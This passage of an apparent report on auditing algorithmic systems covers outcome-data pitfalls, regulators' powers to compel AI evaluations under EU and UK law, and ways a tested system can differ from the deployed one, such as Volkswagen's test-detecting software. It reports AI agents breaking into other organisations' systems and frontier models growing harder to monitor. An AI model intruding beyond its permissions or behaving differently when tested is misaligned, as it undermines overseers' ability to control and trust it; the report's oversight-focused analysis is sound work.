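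The most important measure depends on how the score is used. If a high score can put someone in jail, the false positive rate matters because it measures how often people who would have done nothing wrong get high scores. Some agencies use such scores to decide who gets extra help, and in those cases the harmful mistake may be a score that is too low.

ProPublica also made an error in building its table, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified it. ProPublica dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they had one. This raised the overall reoffending rate from the correct 36.2% to 45.1%. It also inflated the PPV, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among non-reoffenders and the second only among reoffenders. An analyst can avoid this error by excluding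 everyone scored too late for a full follow-up period, whether or not they were rearrested.

### Outcomes known only for some people

Judges had released some of the Broward defendants and detained others, and a detained person has little opportunity to commit a new offence. This is the problem of selective labels, where an evaluator knows the true outcome only if the decision allowed it to be observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when loan officers approved a loan that a model would have refused, but there was no repayment to check when they refused a loan that the model would have approved. Fraud investigations usually have the opposite gap, because agencies investigate the people a score flags and learn little about the rest.

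The safest response is to calculate the range of possible base rates. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of those released reoffend. The base rate is 14% if none of the 300 detained defendants would have reoffended, and 44% if all of them would have. This range requires no assumptions about the detained defendants, but it is often too wide to be useful. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) points out that judges tend to detain the most dangerous people, so the rate among those released, here 20%, probably understates the base rate.

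Weighting the released defendants to resemble the detained ones may not help. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the judges knew. If judges never release a certain kind of defendant, no released defendant can represent that kind. They propose filling in the missing outcomes using cases in which experts consistently agree. This assumes that the experts are right when they agree, so the method adds any prejudice they share to the data.

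Courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random offer another remedy. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used 595,186 New York City cases heard by 268 bail judges. Random assignment makes every judge's cases alike on average, so if one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would match the rate for all defendants, on average. No judge is quite so lenient, so the economists plotted misconduct rates among released defendants against the judges' release rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would miss court or be arrested if released.

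They used a similar extrapolation to test their own algorithm, which predicted misconduct without using race. When set to release 73% of defendants, the city's actual rate, the algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. An uncorrected estimate from released defendants alone was 1.2 points lower. Selective labels therefore biased the estimate only slightly in New York, but they could bias it more where judges release far fewer people. The method also assumes that the line continues in the same way beyond the most lenient judges.

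### The Swedish random sample

The best remedy is to investigate some people at random, whatever their scores. Försäkringskassan did this in 2017 for the benefit it pays to parents who stay home with a sick child, so Lighthouse Reports had 1,047 randomly selected cases to analyse in its 2024 audit.

The random cases show how common each group is among applicants and how often its members make mistakes. Lighthouse Reports applied those shares to all 977,730 applicants. Men made up 43.94% of the random sample, for example, which implies about 429,600 male applicants. To get each group's false positive rate, the reporters divided the number of members the model had wrongly selected by the estimated number who had made no mistake.

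| Group and comparison | Selection rate | False positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | over 1.5 times | over 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish | almost 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No university degree, compared with a degree | 3.3 times | over 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Below median income, compared with above | almost 3 times | over 3 times | 1.09 times |

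The model selected only about 0.5% of applicants, so even for women the chance of a wrongful investigation was below 1%.

The result for women is hard to defend with the argument that applied to COMPAS. Women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men, and when base rates are equal, a score can have both equal PPVs and equal error rates. The sample was small, so if about a fifth of applicants make a mistake, the margin of error on the difference between women and men is about five percentage points. But even a true difference of that size would make women's false positive rate only about 1.4 times men's, if PPVs and false negative rates were equal.

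The argument is stronger for people with a foreign background or without a degree. Their PPVs were higher, as one would expect if they did make more mistakes. Even so, they accounted for a larger share of the people selected than of the mistakes in the random sample.

The agency designed its own fairness procedure after its supervisor criticised the model. A group fails the initial check if its share among selected applicants is double or half its share in the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so their share of selected applicants could fall to 22% before they failed the check. The model would then be selecting about 3.5 women for every man. A group that passes needs no further check. Lighthouse Reports applied the procedure to the 2017 data and found that the model would have been acceptable for use.

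A random sample solves the problem only if caseworkers examine randomly selected cases as thoroughly as flagged ones. If they look harder at flagged applicants, they will find more mistakes there, and the model will look more accurate than it is. The Swedish data also came in five versions, each broken down by a single trait, so nobody could check whether women with a foreign background fared worse than women overall or people with a foreign background overall.

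### Outcomes that measure enforcement

ProPublica measured reoffending by new arrests, which depend on policing as well as conduct. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, and a score flags 70% of the reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in both groups. Police then arrest 300 of the reoffenders in group A but only 200 in group B, regardless of their scores. The records will show a false positive rate of 27% for A and 33% for B, because a flagged reoffender who escapes arrest is counted as a false positive. A score that treats both groups alike thus appears biased against the less policed one. Heavy policing can also disadvantage a group directly, by adding arrests to people's records and so raising their future scores.

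Benefit agencies face a similar problem when they define fraud. Caseworkers at Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, checked a random sample of parents' applications and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them. The agency counted two or more wrong days as fraud, without investigating whether the parent meant to cheat. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraud. With a cut-off of four days, the figure would have been just over 6%.

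An analyst cannot detect this kind of bias from the same records alone. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that observational data cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels, and suggests comparing the recorded outcome with another one or checking a subset of cases more closely. For a benefit score, an analyst could use the amount wrongly paid instead of a suspicion of fraud, and have investigators recheck a random subset without seeing the scores or the applicants' backgrounds. Both remedies assume that the new measure is less affected by the original bias. Where neither is possible, a statistical model of the recording errors can correct the results, as *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) does for a pretrial risk tool, but the accuracy of the correction depends on how well the model describes those errors.

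### Averages and thresholds

Analysts often compare hit rates, the share of investigations that find something, because a lower rate for one group can indicate that the agency investigates that group on weaker evidence. But hit rates can also differ when the agency holds everyone to the same standard. Suppose an agency investigates everyone with at least a 20% chance of having committed fraud. In group A, half of the people above that line have a 25% chance and half have a 75% chance. In group B, half have a 25% chance and half have a 35% chance. The hit rates will be 50% for group A and 30% for group B.

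To find out whether both groups were held to the same standard, the analyst should compare people just above the line, who in this example have a 25% chance in both groups. This requires individual scores, the threshold in force and enough cases near it, and it assumes that staff did not push particular cases over the line. With 100 people from each group and hit rates around 25%, the difference has a margin of error of about 12 points. Comparing people just above the line with people just below it shows how being flagged affects someone, for example whether it delays their payments.

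A system can pass a threshold comparison and still disadvantage one group. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull point out in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2020) that standard tests of this type detect prejudice and inaccurate stereotypes, but not the use of race as an accurate predictor of risk. Their measure compares defendants with the same potential for misconduct, as in the algorithm study. In the 2022 version, they attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York to the disparate impact of judges' decisions.

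### Missing group labels

Many records leave out race or ethnicity, and those that include it may record an official's judgment. ProPublica's race data came from the sheriff's classifications, which may not match how defendants describe themselves.

Inferring a person's group from name and address is riskier with outcome data than with the advertising tests, where labelling errors only made a real gap look smaller. Suppose a fraud score flags 30% of people in one district and 10% in another of equal size, regardless of ethnicity. Group A makes up 80% of the first district and 20% of the second, and group B makes up the rest. The true flag rates are 26% for A and 14% for B. An analyst who labels everyone by the majority group in their district would report 30% for A and 10% for B, a gap of 20 points instead of 12. The error exaggerates the gap here because the score and the label both depend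 on address.

To correct for this, the analyst can ask a random subset of people for their ethnicity, then compare the true and inferred labels separately for flagged and unflagged people. This assumes that those who answer resemble those who do not. A better option is for a national statistics office to link the records to its own population data and release only totals. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) used a score from the Dutch student-finance agency to test a tool for use when no labels are available. The tool groups similar cases and looks for groups that the system treats unusually badly. It can show where to investigate, but someone still has to find out who is in those groups.

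### Human overrides

A final decision in the records may reflect the score, the official who read it or both. When Lighthouse Reports presented its results, Försäkringskassan did not dispute them, but argued that wrongful selection was no disadvantage because a human investigator always made the final decision. That argument would be relevant if the audit had measured who lost benefits, but it measured who was investigated, and the model had chosen those people.

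An analyst should calculate disparities separately for the score, the official's response and the final result. Officials may overrule a score for reasons they never record, so comparing cases where they followed it with cases where they overruled it does not show whether the score or the official was right. A randomised trial avoids this problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Wisconsin in which judges saw a risk score in only some bail hearings, chosen at random.

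Such a trial also partly solves the selective-labels problem, even though nobody observes what the detained people would have done if released. For example, a trial might have 1,000 defendants in each arm, with judges releasing 700 and detaining 300 in both. Of those released, 140 reoffend when judges lack the score and 120 when they have it. Random assignment means that both arms began with about the same number of people who would reoffend if released. Judges with the score must therefore have detained about 20 more of them, and about 20 fewer people who would not have reoffended.

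In the real trial, the score did not make judges' decisions more accurate. The algorithm alone generally did worse than the judges, whether or not they had the score. This comparison is less precise because the trial has no outcomes for people the algorithm would have released but judges detained. D'Amour explains that an analyst can only calculate the best and worst cases for that group.

### Changes partway through

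Agencies retrain models and change thresholds, so a single error rate for the whole period may not be accurate for any version of the system. Analysts can avoid this by splitting the records by model version and threshold, then plotting flag rates and error rates by month. If the agency did not record its changes, a sudden jump in the flag rate may reveal one.

The applicants can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose a model flags 20% of young applicants and 5% of older ones. If young people rise from a third of applicants to 60%, the overall flag rate rises from 10% to 14%. An analyst can test for this by comparing rates within each age group, or by recalculating both periods with the same mix of ages. Both methods require records that include the traits that changed. If the agency kept the old version of the model, it can determine whether the model changed by running both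 versions on the same cases.

### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam wanted a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate, a task caseworkers did by hand. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, leaving out sex, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

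The city tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports could not see individual records because of data protection law, so it designed tests that the city ran and returned as totals for each group. The results for the original model had the same pattern as COMPAS:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
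|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city chose to equalise the number of wrongly flagged applicants as a share of all applicants in each group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

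The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. On the test data, the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

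The city then ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Women were more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, by 22%, and Dutch nationals were more likely than non-Dutch nationals. Both biases were the reverse of the original model's. The model was meant to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. In November 2023 the city stopped the pilot and returned to using caseworkers, whose own bias it had already measured.

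Part of the failure probably arose because the threshold suited the training data but was too low in practice. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. Raising the threshold could have reduced the number of investigations. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have contributed, and *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) warns that its harm can stay hidden unless analysts check each group's error rates before and after. The training labels also came from caseworkers' subjective judgments.

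The difference could also be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of women and 16.4% of men in two groups of 800, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but the 3.6-point gap would have a margin of error of about 3.8 points. The pilot is therefore stronger evidence that the fairness result from testing did not carry over than that the model had a lasting bias against women.

The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check does not include the pilot's results. It was last changed in September 2025 and marks the system as out of use, but it still lists more equal treatment and better accuracy as advantages. Both claims are based on tests run before the pilot.

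### What outcome data can and cannot establish

With complete records, an evaluator can establish how often a system was wrong, which groups its errors affected and whether either changed over time. The evaluator usually cannot establish why the system made its decisions. Lighthouse Reports knew that the Swedish model selected women more often, but could not tell which information produced the difference because it had neither the model nor its list of inputs. In Rotterdam, the reporters had the model but not the outcomes, so they could examine how it reached its decisions but could not establish how often it was wrong.

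Outcome records also cannot show how a model would treat a kind of case it has never received. If a fraud-scoring model has never scored an application from a refugee, its error rates on past applicants will not show how it would score one.

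## How regulators compel an evaluation

A regulator with the right legal power can test a model on a new kind of case and read the output. Few regulators can do this, and those that can usually have to start by asking questions.

The table lists the powers in order of depth, from the company's own account of its system to tests that the regulator runs itself.

| Power | What it yields | Who does the testing | What the company can usually contest |
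|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | The company's description of its system | The company, if anyone | Scope and deadline |
| Demand for documents | Manuals, test results and incident reports | The company, before the demand | Scope and legal privilege |
| Data for vetted researchers | Records of what users saw and did | Researchers, using past behaviour only | Whether it holds the data; security; trade secrets |
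| Demonstration or test run by the company | Behaviour on cases the regulator specifies | The company, while the regulator watches | Scope and practicality |
| Inspection | Files, systems and staff explanations on the spot | Officials or an auditor | The legality of the order |
| Direct access to the model or code | Answers to any input, and sometimes the inner workings | The regulator or its experts | Terms of access and the experts' independence |

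Deeper access is not always more useful to a regulator. An investigator may learn more about what a company knew from an internal test report written a year before the investigation than from a week of querying the system.

### Written questions

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer questions in writing under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders about companion chatbots to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested the chatbots for harm to children before and after release, how they developed the characters, how they made money from users' engagement and what they did with the conversations.

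Anyone can query a public companion chatbot, so the FTC's 6(b) orders are most useful for getting what outsiders cannot see, such as internal test results and complaints. The FTC can also make a company compile figures it does not already keep, which a records request generally cannot do. But the orders yield only reports and answers. A company can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel an order, and if it still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a court to enforce the order.

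These studies are slow. In December 2020 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to nine social media and video companies, and its staff published the report in September 2024. They also tend to be small, because US agencies need clearance from the White House budget office before putting the same questions to ten or more parties. The FTC is not allowed to publish trade secrets, so its reports often combine the companies' answers, and readers cannot tell which company did what.

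Written answers can also be wrong. In July 2024 Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, fined TikTok £1.875 million for giving it inaccurate data about the use of the app's parental controls. Ofcom had planned to publish the figures in a report on child safety. A regulator that can only ask questions may have no way to discover such an error unless the company admits it, as TikTok did.

### Data for vetted researchers

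The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 requires them to let qualifying researchers collect data that is public on the service, such as posts and like counts. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for data that only the platform holds.

The researcher applies to a national regulator. This is often Ireland's, because many large platforms have their EU headquarters there. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their project must concern risks to society in the EU or the platform's efforts to reduce them. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that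 it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides whether to change the request.

This route could fill some of the gaps in sock-puppet audits. A vetted researcher could request records of how long EU users watched each video, which Ibrahim and colleagues lacked for their US audit. The researcher could also request the results of experiments in which the platform showed randomly chosen users a different version of its feed. Those experiments would support causal claims about real people, but only for the changes the platform chose to test. The researcher still could not submit a new case to the model.

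The European Commission enforced the rule on public data on 5 December 2025, when it fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the Digital Services Act. The Commission found that X's terms of service forbade eligible researchers to collect public data independently and that its application process put up unnecessary barriers. The fine also covered the misleading design of X's blue checkmark and defects in its advertising archive. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023, so researchers waited nearly two years for a ruling on access to public data. The decision did not cover the newer route to private data.

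### Audits, inspections and tests run by the company

The Digital Services Act also requires each of these large platforms to commission an independent audit every year. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, who must have access to its data and premises and can test its algorithms. The Act limits conflicts of interest, for example by barring firms that sold the platform other services in the previous year. If the auditor finds fault, the platform must say within a month what it will change or why it will not. Platforms publish the reports but can remove confidential information, so the public often sees the auditor's conclusion without the evidence behind it.

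The Commission can also inspect a platform's premises, where its officials can copy records and require staff to explain how the algorithms work. It can order remote access to databases and algorithms too. In January 2025 it told X to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it, and to preserve documents about future changes. It also told X to open some of its commercial APIs so that it could check directly how X moderated content and how accounts spread. The Commission could therefore collect evidence without relying on X's summaries, though the APIs carried posts and accounts, not inputs to the ranking model.

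In the UK, section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom require a company to show it remotely, in real time, how its systems and algorithms operate, or what the service produces during a test of a kind that Ofcom has specified. Ofcom could, for example, ask a video platform to create 20 accounts registered as 13-year-olds, have each watch the same dieting videos, and show what the feed recommends next. This would resemble the sock-puppet audits described earlier, except that the platform could not treat the accounts as bots and shut them down. Ofcom could also see signals inside the system, such as the age the platform had inferred for each account.

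But the company runs the test and knows in advance what Ofcom wants to see. To depend less on the company, Ofcom can carry out an audit or appoint an outside specialist, called a skilled person, to report on the service at the company's expense. A company that breaks the Act risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and managers can be prosecuted over false answers.

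Those penalties work less well on companies with little presence in the country. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the US message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US court, arguing that British rules could not bind it.

### The EU AI Act, step by step

The EU AI Act gives regulators the deepest of these powers over AI models. It covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and are often built into other companies' products. Only the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can enforce its rules for these providers (European Parliament Think Tank, 2026). All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must keep technical documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents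 and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The process usually starts with Article 91, which lets the Commission request the documentation that the provider must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the provider does not reply, the Commission can send a further request that exposes the provider to a fine for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

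The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself on two grounds. The AI Office can test whether a provider is complying with the Act if the provider's answers under Article 91 were insufficient. Even without a failed request for information, it can investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. In either case, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about the provider's internal tests and safeguards.

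The Commission can then request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, specifies that this can include white-box access, as defined earlier: the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. The access can match or exceed what the provider gives its own employees.

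The Commission can also set a minimum speed and volume for the queries, which can determine what an evaluation is able to find. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each query, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent queries is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs with probability p on each query, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent queries is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p when p is small. To show with 95% confidence that a behaviour occurs less than once in 10,000 queries, an evaluator therefore needs about 30,000 queries with no cases. At one query every ten seconds, that takes three and a half days. If the provider allowed only 100 queries a day, it would take 300 days, and the provider might have replaced the model by then.

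The regulation also lets the Commission require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the tests, where necessary to protect the evaluation. A provider that kept the questions could train a later model to answer them well, so the Commission could not safely reuse them.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose them from the scientific panel, from a standing list or through a tender. To judge their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or funding, and any contracts with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object that an expert lacks the required independence or skills, but cannot veto the appointment.

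A provider can ask for more time. It can also argue that the requested access goes beyond what the evaluation needs, because the regulation requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. If the Commission later proposes a fine, the provider gets at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the Commission's file only after receiving those findings. It can also challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

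Under Article 93, the Commission can then order a provider to meet its obligations, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so written answers alone are not enough. The provider can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market temporarily if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

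Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They apply to breaches of the rules, misleading answers and refusal of access (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The ceiling is lower than the 6% in the Digital Services Act and the 4% in European data protection law.

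Fraud scores and hiring software come under a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems, which national authorities will mostly enforce. Those authorities will be able to demand documentation and training data. They will get source code only if they need it to check compliance and tests and documents have not been enough. The EU has postponed these rules to 2027 and 2028, so for now regulators' most extensive powers cover general-purpose models and not the systems that rank benefit claimants.

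### The first four months

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties.

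Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, how they act on outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, also reported more than 30 recipients, in the United States, Europe and Asia.

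Virkkunen confirmed, without naming companies, that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests. She said others had received none because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. The August requests therefore do not show which companies worried the Commission most.

In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. It had found the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to the Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models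 are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation by 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during internal testing.

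Under Article 92, the Commission can open an evaluation to test compliance only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The finding that voluntary documents were insufficient does not by itself meet that condition. If the formal replies under Article 91 are also inadequate, the Commission will have a clear basis for requesting access. It could already open an evaluation to investigate systemic risk.

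According to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. The companies apparently gave this access voluntarily. Voluntary access can start sooner than an Article 92 evaluation, but a company that grants it can usually set the terms and end it.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 compels evaluation in another way. The city does not test anything itself. Since July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. For a tool that selects candidates, the audit reports an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

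impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the audit uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked how many employers had complied. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents a job applicant should be able to find. The students found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, which means fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

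The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that the law does not apply because its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several. Outsiders cannot check this, because they do not know which tools an employer uses or how it uses them. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance": a missing audit could mean either that the employer broke the law or that it lawfully chose not to publish one.

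The audits that do exist can be hard to interpret because a vendor can combine data from several employers in one audit, and each contributing employer can rely on the result. Suppose one employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another's selects 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Each has an impact ratio of 0.6 for the less selected sex. In the combined data, 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women are selected, so the ratio is 1, and both employers could publish that figure.

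New York City's consumer and worker protection department found few violations of Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, that the department had received only two complaints in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and operators failed to direct three-quarters of them to the department.

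Enforcing the law through complaints was always likely to fail, because a candidate who sees no notice has no reason to suspect that software rejected the application. Penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation also give a large employer little reason to publish a damaging audit. The law would have been easier to enforce if it had required employers to report every screening tool to the city, including those they considered outside its scope, because officials could then have checked the exemptions.

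### Objections and replies

Companies object that evaluations expose trade secrets and create security risks. The risk is greatest for model weights, since anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. A regulator that held the weights of several frontier models would be an attractive target for theft. But the Commission can test a model through an API or on the provider's own infrastructure without taking a copy. The implementing regulation also requires outside experts to keep what they learn confidential and follow security protocols. These measures answer the companies' objection, but the public still depends on what the regulator chooses or is allowed to publish.

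Cost is a stronger objection for small companies than for large ones. A small employer in New York may have to pay for an audit of a tool it bought and cannot change, and it would be cheaper for the vendor to pay for one thorough test. Each employer would still have to report its own selection rates, because pooled figures can hide differences between employers. Providers of frontier models already have to evaluate them under the AI Act, and the extra cost of opening an interface to the Commission is small compared with the cost of training. Access to weights and internal systems requires more work from the provider's staff, which is a reason to request it only when queries are not enough.

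Regulators' lack of staff is harder to answer. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission sent its first requests to about as many companies. Reading the replies takes time, and designing tests for a frontier model requires specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, argues that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them.

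Outside experts could fill part of the shortage, but many people with experience of testing frontier models gained it through contracts with the companies that build them. The Commission has to weigh those contracts when it judges independence. If it excludes everyone who has had one, it may have few skilled evaluators left, but if it is lenient, it may appoint evaluators who hope for more work from the company they are testing.

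The AI Office is still working out how such evaluations should run. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, requests advice on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators get extended, employee-like access to a company's models, systems and staff. The Office wants to know who should qualify, how long access should last, what evaluators may publish, and on what grounds a company may redact their reports. It plans to hold a workshop in January 2027.

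## Checking that the evidence shows the real system

An evaluator who obtains answers, records or even full access still has to establish that the system behind them is the one in use. The owner can supply evidence from another version, or recognise testers and treat them differently from other users. This can happen without deceit. For example, a company may give a regulator a test server that runs last month's model with stricter filters because its engineers had that one ready.

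### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. In normal driving, the worst of these vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software could recognise the test because the official procedure was fixed and public. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's violation notice, which lists the position of the steering wheel among the signals the software used.

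Researchers exposed the problem by testing the same cars on the road as well as in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit, hired West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on public roads with portable measuring equipment. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both Volkswagens met the limit in California's official test laboratory.

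Roads have hills and traffic that laboratories do not, so a gap between road and laboratory results did not prove cheating. But the third car, from another manufacturer, stayed within the limit on the same routes except in hilly country, so ordinary road conditions were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results. The EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating in September 2015, the year after the study appeared. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

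### How each route can go wrong

The risk in a paired test or a sock-puppet audit is that the system's owner spots the testers. When TikTok suspended invented accounts, the researchers could at least see that they had lost them. Quiet changes in treatment are worse because the recordings look normal. An employer that recognises invented applicants in a hiring test may ignore them. If the true gap is 4 percentage points and employers discard both members of one pair in five, the test will find a gap of 3.2 points.

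Outcome data can mislead even if every record is genuine. Anyone can search the advertisements on Meta's platforms through its public Ad Library. Carrier Management (2025) carried a Reuters report on internal Meta documents about scam advertisements in Japan. According to the documents, staff identified the searches users ran to find scams, ran them themselves and deleted what looked fraudulent. The stated aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a Meta spokesperson rejected the criticism and said the removals were genuine enforcement.

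Both accounts could be true, since Meta deleted the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. Even so, the searches would no longer represent the rest of the library. Suppose a library holds 10,000 advertisements, 1,000 of them scams, and regulators' usual searches return 2,000, including 200 scams. If the company removes 180 of those 200, the scam rate falls from 10% to about 1% in the search results, but only to about 8% in the whole library.

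In a compelled evaluation, the company usually sets up the system that the regulator tests. It may provide an older model, a version with extra safeguards or a copy without the live data that shapes real decisions. A regulator who watches a demonstration sees real outputs but cannot tell from them which version is running.

### Whether black-box access is enough

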